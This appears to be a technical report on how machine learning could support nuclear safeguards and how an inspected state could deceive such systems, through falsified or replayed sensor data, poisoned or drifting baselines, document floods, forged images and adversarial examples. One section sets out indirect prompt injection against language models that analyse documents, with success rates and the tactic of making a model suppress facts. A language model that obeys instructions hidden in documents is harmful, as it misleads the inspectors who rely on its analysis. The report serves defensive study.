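| Losses used in training | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Loss 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
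| Loss 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Small losses everywhere | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Larger random losses, one place at a time | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Random losses everywhere at once | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

A model that had learned one pattern almost perfectly was nearly useless against the others. Artificial losses helped a lot, but the two sets that helped most with the hardest loss also made the model worse at recognising normal operation.

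For safeguards, the "Worst" column matters more than the average. The last two rows have almost the same average, and an inspectorate that compared only averages might prefer the larger random losses. A state that knew the model's weaknesses would choose Loss 3, where that model scores 0.06. Material accounting uses a guaranteed probability of detection for the same reason.

Even the worst score here is optimistic, because the researchers fixed the three losses in advance. An operator could look for a fourth, and including it could lower the worst score but not raise it. None of the Sandia simulations included an opponent who tried a diversion, saw how the model responded and adjusted. They also included no falsified readings, only ordinary measurement error. Their detection rates therefore apply to an operator who diverts material without tampering with the instruments.

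### Why false readings are hard to keep consistent

An operator who falsifies one reading may have to falsify many others, because matter and energy are conserved. Material that leaves one vessel must reach the next, stay in the pipe or go somewhere else.

In a simple example, two tanks are joined by a pipe. Tank A holds 1,000 litres when full, and the operator pumps 100 litres an hour from it towards tank B, which starts empty. Of those 100 litres, 20 disappear on the way. The inspectors trust the level sensor in B but not the one in A.

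| | Start | After 5 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real level in A | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Trusted level in B | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| Level in A that would make the total 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |

If the operator reports A truthfully, the total after five hours is 900 litres and the loss is obvious. To hide it, the operator has to report 600 litres in A. Any flow meter on the pipe must then show 80 litres an hour leaving A instead of 100. After ten hours A is empty, but its reported level is 200 litres. When the next 1,000 litres arrive, the reported level becomes 1,200 in a tank that holds 1,000. The operator could claim that the new batch was only 800 litres, but would then also have to falsify the records of the vessel that supplied it.

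Temperature adds a separate check. Suppose a heater puts 42 megajoules into A after five hours. That much heat warms 500 kilograms of water by 20 °C but would warm 600 kilograms by only about 17 °C. An operator who falsified the level reading would also have to falsify the thermometer reading, by the right amount and at the right time.

The trusted sensor is valuable even if the operator can predict its reading from knowing what is in tank B, because the operator cannot change the reading without changing what is in the tank. Unlike random sampling of containers, this check does not depend on secrecy.

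The check can miss small losses. If each level sensor has a standard error of 5 litres, the total has a standard error of about 7 litres, and a loss must reach about 23 litres before a single comparison detects it 95% of the time. The check also covers only what happens between the two tanks, so if material disappears before it reaches A, every figure in the table can be true. And if another liquid replaces the missing 20 litres an hour, B will hold 500 litres after five hours, as expected. A trusted radiation detector on B could still reveal the replacement, because a fifth of the liquid would be something else. Inspectors therefore need trusted instruments where material enters an area, and some of those instruments must measure what the liquid contains.

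Operators of power grids use similar checks. Berkeley Lab compared two separate measurement systems on a grid, because an attacker who manipulated either one would create discrepancies between them. A US Department of Energy project uses a physical model of the grid to correct falsified readings. According to the project, existing protection is limited when an adversary sends false signals to several places at once. The operator of a nuclear plant already has access to all the equivalent places in the plant.

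A model that has learned how readings normally fit together is easier to deceive than a trusted sensor. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker could train a model on an industrial network's own data and use it to generate fake sensor readings. A plant operator could do the same with the years of data it already has.

### Plants where only some instruments are authenticated

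An inspectorate can't put its own sealed instruments at every point in a large plant. It has been reluctant to use the operator's instruments, partly because it can't easily tell whether someone has tampered with them. *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing in Facility Operations* (Grimes, Otto and Wilson, 2022) studied a compromise in which inspectors authenticate some of the operator's instruments and use the rest with caution.

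The researchers first developed an algorithm that finds signs of particular activities in a plant's operating data. They then used machine learning to work out how hard it would be to hide those signs by falsifying readings from the other instruments without being detected. This is much closer to the real problem than a test on unfalsified data, because it measures how much a falsifier can still hide when some readings cannot be altered.

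The method could also help an inspectorate decide which instruments to authenticate first. In the tank example, a trusted sensor in B exposes a loss from the pipe, but the same sensor in a tank that nothing flows into would expose very little. In the enrichment study, Shoman and Honnold found that their model relied heavily on a few signals, mostly masses inferred from radiation, and hardly at all on temperature and pressure. Authenticating those few would protect the model much more than authenticating the same number at random. After retraining, the model might come to depend on the remaining signals, so the inspectors would have to repeat the analysis.

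Authentication has to begin close to the sensor. Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* describes a metals refinery where the operators' displays looked normal while the electrical signals, tapped directly from the sensor wires, showed failed sensors and wrongly set valves. The study was meant to diagnose unreliable pumps and sensors rather than detect deception. In a plant under safeguards, however, an operator could alter data between the wire and the display, and inspectors who received only the displayed values could not detect the change.

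### Replayed and injected reactor signals

The most detailed tests on real data come from Purdue University, whose small research reactor, PUR-1, has fully digital controls. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who makes the reactor appear to have shut down while it is still running at high power. They trained a network on normal operation to predict the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. The system raises an alarm if the average prediction error over the last 5 or 60 seconds is too high.

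The method classified 93% of the seconds in the attack data correctly and flagged about 81% of the seconds it should have. Most of the misses came at the start of an attack, before the false readings had moved far from the real ones. In normal operation, it raised false alarms on 0.8% of seconds, or about 46 seconds in a typical run of an hour and a half. An inspectorate that watched a plant all year would need a much stricter rule for raising alarms.

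Dahm and his colleagues also checked whether related signals agreed. They falsified one, two and then five signals, and counted how many of the flagged moments broke each rule.

| Falsified signals | Neutron count disagrees with its rate of change | Rate of change disagrees with rod movement | Rod position disagrees with rod movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
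| Count, rate of change and three rod positions | 0% | 24.5% | 94% |

When the attacker falsified the rate of change as well as the count, the first contradiction disappeared but a weaker one appeared. Falsifying the rod positions too made things worse for the attacker, because a separate signal still showed that the rods were not moving. As with the tanks, the false readings still contradicted the related readings that the attacker had left unchanged. An attacker who could falsify every related signal would avoid this kind of contradiction.

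In a replay attack, the attacker records real readings and plays them back later. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, tested this on the same reactor. They recorded 20 seconds of steady operation and repeated it five times to cover up an emergency shutdown. Their model compresses nine signals into a short description and tries to rebuild them from it, which works badly if the signals don't fit together as they did in training. When one to six signals were false, the model identified which ones with at least 95% accuracy. The three signals for rod movement were real in every test, so the results do not show what would happen if an attacker replayed all nine.

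Replaying old sensor readings is hard to detect when a plant is running steadily, because yesterday's readings look like today's. Dahm and his colleagues cite a 2009 proof that, under certain assumptions, a standard statistical detector performs little better than chance during a replay. The remedy proposed at the time was watermarking, in which the control system makes small random changes to the process and checks that the readings respond. An earlier recording would not show those responses. Sandia used the same principle when it shone lamps in front of a surveillance camera. But in a nuclear plant the operator runs the control system and would know the random changes. Inspectors could use a watermark only if they controlled both the change and the sensor that measures the response.

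### An operator is not an intruder

Both Purdue studies assume that an outsider has broken into the reactor's network but can't reach the lowest layer, where the physical equipment is. In the study by Dahm and his colleagues, the attacker also knows nothing about the detection model. Most work on false sensor data makes similar assumptions because it is meant to protect an honest operator, whereas in safeguards the operator may be deceiving the inspectors.

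Dahm and his colleagues treat a false reading very close to the truth as harmless, because it would not cause anyone to run the reactor unsafely. That is reasonable for safety but wrong for safeguards, where small errors add up. In a plant that processes 10,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% that always favours the operator amounts to 10 kilograms, more than one significant quantity. The attacks at Purdue each lasted less than two minutes and changed the readings dramatically, whereas an operator could spread a diversion over a year.

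An operator can also change how the plant runs and send true data about it, whereas an intruder has to send false data. The true data would pass authentication and obey the conservation of mass. A model could detect the change only if the new way of running the plant differed from the patterns in its training data, and the operator might have an innocent explanation ready, such as a different type of fuel or a repair.

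The operator, however, faces difficulties that an intruder who needs only two minutes can mostly ignore. Its staff need true readings to run the plant safely, so it would have to maintain both a true and a false set for as long as the deception lasted. The false set would have to agree with the declarations, the inspectors' own samples and any trusted instrument, even during leaks and breakdowns.

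None of the Purdue results applies directly to a dishonest operator. The tests show that software can find contradictions among real, noisy signals when some of them are true. They provide little evidence about how many signals would have to stay true to expose an operator that had prepared for years.

### Learning "normal" from a period the state controls

According to the 2021 study, a model trained at one reprocessing plant would probably work poorly at another, even one of the same type, because equipment and layout vary. Inspectors would therefore train a separate model for each plant on that plant's data. If the state is already diverting material during the training period, the model learns diversion as part of normal operation. The state can poison the training data this way without knowing anything about the model.

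Suppose one part of a plant should pass on all the plutonium it receives, but the operator takes 0.5% throughout the training period. The network learns to predict an output of 99.5% of the input. As long as the operator keeps taking the same share, the residual stays close to zero. In the plant that handles 10,000 kilograms a year, that share would be 50 kilograms a year.

Ordinary accounting doesn't have this weakness because its baseline doesn't come from past data, as a learned model's does. Matter is conserved, so the expected value of MUF is zero if no material is removed, and a steady loss adds to the running total in every period. The operator would have to falsify its records to hide the loss, and inspectors test for that with the D statistic.

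The shortage of data makes poisoning easier. One year of poisoned data would have little influence on a model trained on a hundred years, but a real plant might have only three years of data, and the poisoned year would then make up a third of the training data.

Shoman and Honnold ran an experiment that resembles an accidental poisoning. They trained their model on data in which the normal temperatures and pressures were wrong, then tested it on correct data. It performed about as well as before because it relied little on those signals. They expected that shifting the mass signals would have done serious damage. The harm from a false baseline therefore depends on which signals it affects, and is greatest for those that reveal a loss of material.

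### Gradual drift

Even a model first trained on clean data needs retraining as the plant changes, and each retraining gives the state another chance to influence what the model treats as normal. Shoman, Cipiti and their colleagues simulated two kinds of disturbance, one temporary and one that permanently changed the plant. In both cases, prediction errors stayed high after the disturbance ended, so the model was worse at detecting losses until it was retrained.

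If the changes are slow enough, a model that keeps updating may never raise an alarm. A simple baseline shows why. Each month, it moves part of the way towards the latest reading:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (reading − old baseline)

In this example, a = 0.5, so the baseline moves halfway toward the reading each month, and the alarm threshold is 3 units. The reading starts at the baseline and then rises by 1 unit a month.

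| Month | Gap from a frozen baseline | Gap from an updated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 (alarm) | 1.9 |
| 12 | 12 (alarm) | 2.0 |

The gap between the reading and the updated baseline levels off at the monthly change divided by a, here 2 units, and never reaches the threshold. After a year the reading is 12 units from where it started. Comparing the reading with the frozen baseline raises an alarm in the fourth month.

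Computer-security researchers have shown that gradually changing the training data can teach software that detects network attacks to accept abnormal activity as normal. They call this boiling-frog poisoning. In 2019, Shoman and Cipiti described a milder version of the problem that involves no adversary. They considered using a running average to correct for badly matched sensors, but noted that a long period of abnormal operation would distort the average. The published simulations of reprocessing don't test a state that deliberately causes such a drift, so nobody knows how slow the drift would have to be to escape a realistic model, or whether the state could obtain a useful amount of material in time.

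### Protecting the baseline

The most direct remedy is to train only on periods that inspectors have verified. They could choose a period between two physical inventories, take more samples than usual, and use the data only if the material balance closes. Shoman and Cipiti considered a certified period for calibrating sensors and described it as expensive and time-consuming. Verification can also miss losses that are too small for material accounting to detect reliably. If the standard error of MUF is 4 kilograms, a loss of 4 kilograms during the reference period has only a 26% chance of raising an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate. If the loss went undetected, the model could learn that rate of loss as normal.

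A state would find it harder to control data from sites in other states. Since models probably transfer poorly between plants, inspectors may be able to use such data only for rough checks, such as whether one plant's evaporator loses far more than similar ones elsewhere. Simulations are another independent source of data. The enrichment study suggests that a simulation doesn't have to match a plant in every detail if it gets the important signals right. But whoever builds the simulation needs the plant's design, which comes from the state's declarations, so inspectors would have to check that the real plant matches it.

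A frozen baseline is easy to maintain because the inspectorate only has to keep running the original model. As the plant ages, however, the frozen model will produce more and more false alarms. An updated model can instead miss gradual losses because it learns to treat them as normal. It therefore makes sense to run both, using the updated model to detect sudden losses and the frozen one to show how far "normal" has moved since the last verified period. When the two disagree, inspectors can ask the operator what changed and look for evidence of it, such as a new pump or a different type of fuel.

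Inspectors could also refuse to retrain a model until they have measured the plant's contents again. A state could then no longer shift the model's baseline just by causing a disturbance and waiting for the update. But each measurement requires samples and laboratory time, so at a plant that changes often, repeated measurements could use up much of the saving the model was meant to provide.

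## Declarations, publications and other documents

A state can falsify a document more freely than a sensor reading, which has to fit the physics of the plant. It writes its own declarations, and it may influence much of what its scientists and newspapers publish. Inspectors can find falsified accounting figures by remeasuring the material. Checking that a declaration is complete is harder, because they can't measure material in a laboratory that the state never mentioned.

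### Collecting documents and comparing them with declarations

Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has collected news, scientific papers and other public material in a database called the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, staff searched the web by hand, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to upload them, as Skoeld, Courbon and Spence recall in *OSIS 2.0* (2018). A new version in 2018 automated the collecting and formatting but left analysts to judge whether a document was relevant, how to categorise it and who should receive it.

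Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describe the process in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*. OSIS continuously searches the web and copies what it finds. Analysts then review, tag and annotate the documents and maintain a library of the relevant ones. Subject experts validate this information before the Agency combines it with other evidence. Analysts also search the scientific literature to see whether a country's research matches its declared nuclear activities. They study trade data too, and member states help them with sources in other languages, according to the IAEA's plan for outside support, *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*.

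Suppose a state declares no work on separating plutonium, but an analyst finds a university paper on the subject and a purchase record for suitable equipment. Neither proves a violation, since the paper may be theoretical and the equipment may have other uses. Together they give the Agency a reason to ask a question or request a visit.

These searches depend on exact words, so an analyst can miss a paper that describes the same process in different terms. Parada and colleagues report that the IAEA had built prototypes of two improvements to OSIS. One ranked new documents by predicted relevance, and the other sorted documents by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing.

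### Tools in use and prototypes

In *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*, IAEA staff Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024) described models for relevance and classification as still under development. By its January 2025 workshop, the IAEA listed ranking among the tools already helping its analysts, but it gave no error rate.

Automatically comparing declarations with all other information seems further off. In January 2026 the IAEA was still seeking outside support to analyse the consistency of large volumes of data and to convert documents in many formats into usable text. It also wanted to process material in many languages inside its air-gapped network, which has no outside connections.

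Several American laboratories have built prototypes. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes a text classifier called NukeLM and a program that distinguishes between authors with the same name. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* reports tests of whether language models could work out locations from open-source text. Ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation made the answers less accurate, so the researchers checked them against authoritative geographic data.

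Parada and colleagues also suggest retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from a store of documents. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the analyst's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages. Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a research prototype of this kind, *RADIANT-LLM*, for nuclear safety, security and safeguards.

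Retrieval lets inspectors see which passages the model received and add or remove documents without retraining it. But the model's answers can still contain fabrications, and experts at the IAEA workshop warned that such systems have trouble detecting when they lack the information to answer. References let an analyst check the claims in an answer, but they don't show whether the software missed a relevant document.

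### False statements and omissions

If a state declares that a laboratory is a warehouse, the declaration misleads a person as easily as it misleads software. Confirming that the declaration came from the state doesn't show that it is true, but the declaration does commit the state to a claim that inspectors can test. They can visit the building, compare the site plan with satellite images, and check whether later declarations agree with this one. In its 2022–2023 plan, the IAEA proposed using machine learning to find discrepancies in site plans.

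When a state omits something from its declarations, inspectors have no statement to test. Syria never declared the reactor at Dair Alzour, and no analysis of its declarations alone could have located the building. Inspectors need a source that the state doesn't control, such as a foreign supplier's export records, a co-author in another country or a satellite.

Additional sources help most when they are independent. Suppose three sources each have a 30% chance of revealing an undeclared laboratory. If they are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same news agency, the chance is still 30%. A model that counts the documents supporting a claim could easily count three reports from one agency as independent, so analysts have to trace each report to its origin.

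### Floods of misleading material

Someone could also publish so much misleading material that analysts run out of time. In an invented example, OSIS collects 10,000 documents in a month, 20 of which matter. A model flags 18 of those 20 and 1% of the rest, and analysts have time to read 150 documents. Someone then publishes 1,000 fake articles on nuclear subjects, and the model flags half of them. The analysts read the flagged documents in random order.

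| Situation | Documents flagged | Relevant documents flagged | Relevant documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake articles | 118 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 fake articles | 618 | 18 | about 4 |
| Same, after source checks remove 90% of the flagged fakes | 168 | 18 | about 16 |

A flood of fake articles works even if analysts believe none of them. It would also work against keyword searches, since the articles would contain the right words. Language models make such a flood much cheaper to produce, but the flood doesn't exploit any particular weakness in the ranking model.

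Provenance, meaning where a document came from and how it reached the inspectors, is the most useful thing to check. Analysts can look at whether an outlet is newly created, whether an author holds a real position, and whether other researchers cite the work. The last row of the table assumes that these checks never remove a genuine document, but they might, since a small local newspaper with no reputation could be the first to report on a construction site.

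### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from text it should only analyse. Somebody can therefore put an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. If a system retrieves several documents at once, an instruction in one could also distort what the model writes about the others.

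A hidden instruction works only against a language model, whereas false statements, omissions and floods of documents also work against human readers. A person who noticed the instruction would find it odd and wouldn't obey it, and a simple classifier probably wouldn't either, because it can only produce a score. Authors can still choose words that lower that score, but they could always evade analysts' keyword searches in the same way.

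Recent measurements of how often these instructions work vary widely. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that produced compliance records from documents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked models that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark for similar agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves.

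| Study | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three small open-weight models | 84–90% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models, no added defence | 19.6% as judged by a language model, 15.4% by a simpler check |

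The rates are not directly comparable. In the competition, just over 3% of the 271,000 attempts succeeded. This rate is low partly because an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and also concealed it. The compliance study is closest to safeguards because its models processed technical documents, although the researchers generated those documents themselves.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of attack. Claude Sonnet 5 never followed instructions meant to override its task, and attacks in a category called suppression succeeded 5% of the time. Its average was 10.7%, so other kinds must have worked more often. An inspectorate would care most about instructions that make a model leave something out, since an analyst is less likely to notice a missing fact than a strange one.

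The main defence reflected in these figures is the models' own training. It can make a large difference, but no model in the competition resisted every attack. The organisers found that a model's family and training method mattered more than its general capability. Newer models are not always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Such comparisons can depend on how the attacks were made. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the automated attacker in its tests had trained against Claude models, so the results may not rank other models fairly.

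### What those rates mean for an inspectorate

A low success rate offers limited protection if a state can try many times. If each document has a 0.5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5% per document, at least one attempt would almost certainly succeed. The competitors could see the model's whole conversation and adjust their attacks, which an inspected state normally can't do.

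A state could instead practise on a public model, and would do best to choose the most robust one it could find. In the competition, attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on others 44–81% of the time, while attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on robust ones.

An air gap doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the analysts themselves bring the document in. It does stop a misled model from sending information out, but it may also restrict the inspectorate to weaker models, because the Agency can run a model on its own computers only if it can install the weights there. The three open-weight models in the compliance study did worst by far, but they had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, though the IAEA would have to test the model it uses.

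A hidden instruction also exposes the state to a risk that an ambiguous sentence doesn't. The instruction stays in the inspectors' files, where better software may find it years later. If it is in an official declaration, the state will struggle to explain it as an accident.

Inspectors can limit the damage by reading the documents behind an important answer, and by running an ordinary search alongside the language model to find what it left out. The experts at the 2025 workshop recommended considering smaller, more transparent models for retrieving and classifying text. Using such models to rank documents would also remove most of the opportunity for hidden instructions.

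### Generated documents and forged satellite images

Parada and colleagues quote the IAEA's concern that people could use generative AI to put fake information into open sources. They add that a state could forge satellite images to conceal its own activities or implicate another country. Altering overhead images is not new, and they mention a Swedish state agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by adding trees and fields. Fowler, Bergner and Nitisa warned in *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* (2022) that scientific papers are also at risk.

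Concealment is the harder of the two for a forger. The IAEA buys images directly from commercial companies, so if a state posts a false picture of an empty field, the Agency can order its own picture of it. To hide a building this way, the state would have to alter every image that inspectors might obtain, including those already in the companies' archives.

A forger who wants to implicate another state needs only one convincing image or document to start an inquiry. The IAEA can't simply ignore outside material, because its statute invites members to supply useful information, and some of its investigations of undeclared activities began with such information. It checks what it receives, and Parada and colleagues cite former Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's description of one such check as "google searches and common sense".

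The best-known nuclear forgery, a set of documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, was made without AI. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic, after the Agency had compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. A forger could now use a language model to avoid many clumsy errors of style, but the model couldn't put matching copies in Niger's files.

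Software that detects AI-generated text is of limited use in identifying deception, because honest scientists also write with language models and people can write lies without them. The Next Wave (2025), a journal of the US National Security Agency, describes one such detector and calls the distinction between human and AI authorship critical in some intelligence work. A detector can help analysts find large numbers of similar articles, but an expert still has to judge whether the chemistry in a paper makes sense.

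Forged images of past events are the hardest to refute. If a picture shows a building that has supposedly since been demolished, a new satellite image can't establish whether the building existed. Inspectors can search other companies' archives for images from the same weeks, or visit the site to look for foundations and take samples. If no other image exists and the accused state refuses a visit, they may be unable to tell a forgery from evidence of a real violation. A guilty state can exploit the same uncertainty by dismissing a genuine photograph as a fake. This is easier when the photograph came from an anonymous source than when the company that took it can produce the original.

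## Defences and how to test them

Tracing a document to its origin protects inspectors whether or not they use a machine-learning model. Models that read pictures or sensor data need other protection, because a genuine, signed input can still mislead them. Designers can try to make the model harder to mislead, or screen its inputs. Inspectors can also arrange their other checks so that a misled model does less harm.

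### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the model while it is learning and teaches it the right answers for the altered examples. The objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model f, y is the correct category for the image x, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ within the budget ε, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The inspector in the Hanau study faced a similar problem when choosing a sampling plan against the falsifier's best strategy. Avenhaus and his colleagues could solve that game, but a network's designer can only search for damaging changes and may not find the worst one.

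The linear model with 10,000 inputs shows why adversarial training helps and why it has a drawback. Each weight was 0.01 in size, so a shift of 0.02 in every input lowered the score by 2. Suppose a second model uses only the 100 most informative inputs, with weights of 0.1. The same shift lowers its score by only 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2, so an image that scored 1 still scores 0.8. Adversarial training makes a model more like the second one. But the second model does not use the other 9,900 inputs, so it may make more mistakes on ordinary images.

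*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models. The table shows the most robust model on each of three standard tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

| Test | Largest change per pixel, in steps of 255 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
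| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best ordinary model on ImageNet scores 91%, about 12 points more than the most robust one. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, adversarial training lowered the ImageNet score by an average of 8.5 points.

More computing and better training data make models harder to fool, but only to a limited extent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that correctly classified 73.7% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and projects that accuracy will level off below 100%. People also failed to classify many of the altered pictures that the model got wrong, so some changes within the test's size limit must have damaged the picture itself. Part of the remaining failure rate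 therefore comes from how researchers define a small change.

The training is slow because the designer has to attack the model repeatedly. Faster methods use a weaker attack, but they can collapse, which means the model still resists that attack but no longer resists stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. After the researchers added a protection against collapse, all four runs succeeded, with an accuracy of about 50% under attack. The only method that did better in their comparison took several times as much computing.

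*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can also become too specialised in the attacks used to train it. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. The worst result is the relevant one for safeguards, because an inspected state can choose its attack after the inspectorate has finished training its model.

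Euratom's tool is also difficult to harden because its inspectors train only a small classifier, which sits on top of a large pretrained network. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of one such network, DINOv2, on finding pictures of the same place. Changing each pixel by at most three brightness steps reduced the score, out of a possible 100%, to below 1.6% for every size. If inspectors hardened only the classifier, an attacker could still distort the description of the image that the large network passes to it. Inspectors would have to harden the large network as well, which takes far more computing, although they could do it once and use the result for every camera.

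### A certified radius

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but randomised smoothing does. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain how it works. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the final answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer for a share p of the noisy copies, no change smaller than

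R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the MUF test: it takes a probability and returns the number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The size of a change is now its overall length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

To see why the formula holds, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the original picture. An adversary who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖. Cohen and his co-authors showed that the worst possible model has a straight boundary at right angles to that movement. The share of copies that still get the original answer is then

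Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the same numbers, a change of length 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to about 75%, and one of length 0.64 reduces it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Every other model with the same p keeps at least these shares. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the method suits large networks that nobody fully understands.

The linear example provides a check on the formula. An image that scores 1 lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, noise leaves the answer unchanged 97.7% of the time, and the formula gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the true distance.

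The user has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 90 of 100 copies agree, p could plausibly be as low as 0.836, and the radius the user can claim with 95% confidence falls from 0.64 to 0.49. If 9,000 of 10,000 agree, the radius is 0.63. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 pictures a year, so running even 1,000 copies of each would take more than 100 million runs a year.

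Adding noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen and his co-authors could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against changes up to length 0.5, 37% up to length 1 and 12% up to length 3. More noise extends the guarantee but hides details that the model needs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by using a second model to choose the amount of noise for each picture. This method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at length 1 by 17% of its previous value, but required about 60% more computing.

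### Small changes and rearranged rooms

A radius of 0.64 is smaller than it sounds, because it limits the combined change to all the pixels in a picture. The table compares it with changes to a picture of 10,000 pixels.

| Change | Overall length | Compared with a radius of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels by 0.05 each | 0.5 | Inside |
| Every pixel by 0.02, as in the linear example | 2 | 3 times as large |
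| 500 pixels by 0.4 each, as in the patch example | 8.9 | 14 times as large |
| Every pixel darker by 0.1, as when a lamp fails | 10 | 16 times as large |

The certificate gives no assurance about changes outside the radius, though some, such as a slightly darker room, probably wouldn't mislead the model. Moving equipment or parking a vehicle in front of a cask changes hundreds or thousands of pixels by large amounts. Noise strong enough to extend the guarantee that far would make the picture useless.

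The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the model misses a cask in the original picture, smoothing may certify the miss. Sandia's Limbo models missed many real uranium containers even without an attack, and a certificate for those answers would have been no use to an inspector.

Cameras that digitally sign their images already protect inspectors from small numerical changes to the file. Certifying a model against such changes is therefore most useful for images without that protection, such as photographs from the internet, and least useful where the state controls the scene. Researchers can also certify a model against some other changes, such as limited rotations, but they first have to describe the change mathematically, and nobody can do that for everything an operator could do with a room.

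### Screening the inputs

An inspectorate can look for inputs that somebody has altered, instead of making the model more robust. Farley and Katinas demonstrated a way to screen for attacked images using the fast Fourier transform, which separates a picture into patterns ranging from broad areas of light and shade to detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. Ordinary photographs have most of their contrast in the broad patterns. An adversarial change may be invisible to a person but add an unusual amount of fine detail, which the transform can reveal.

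*Dithering Defense* instead alters every input before the model processes it. Dithering reduces a picture to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which destroys many small adversarial changes. With dithering, the largest version of DINOv2 scored almost 89% against one of the attacks that had reduced its score to below 1.6%.

Both methods need a test against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. An ordinary attacker looks for a change that makes the model wrong. Against a screen that gives each picture a suspicion score s and rejects scores above t, the attacker looks for a change that meets two conditions at once:

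f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and s(x + δ) ≤ t

The second condition rules out some changes but may leave many others. Detectors have a poor record. Wendt wrote in 2022 that new attacks had quickly overcome most proposed defences, and he cited a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Using several detectors doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the attacker can add a condition for evading each one.

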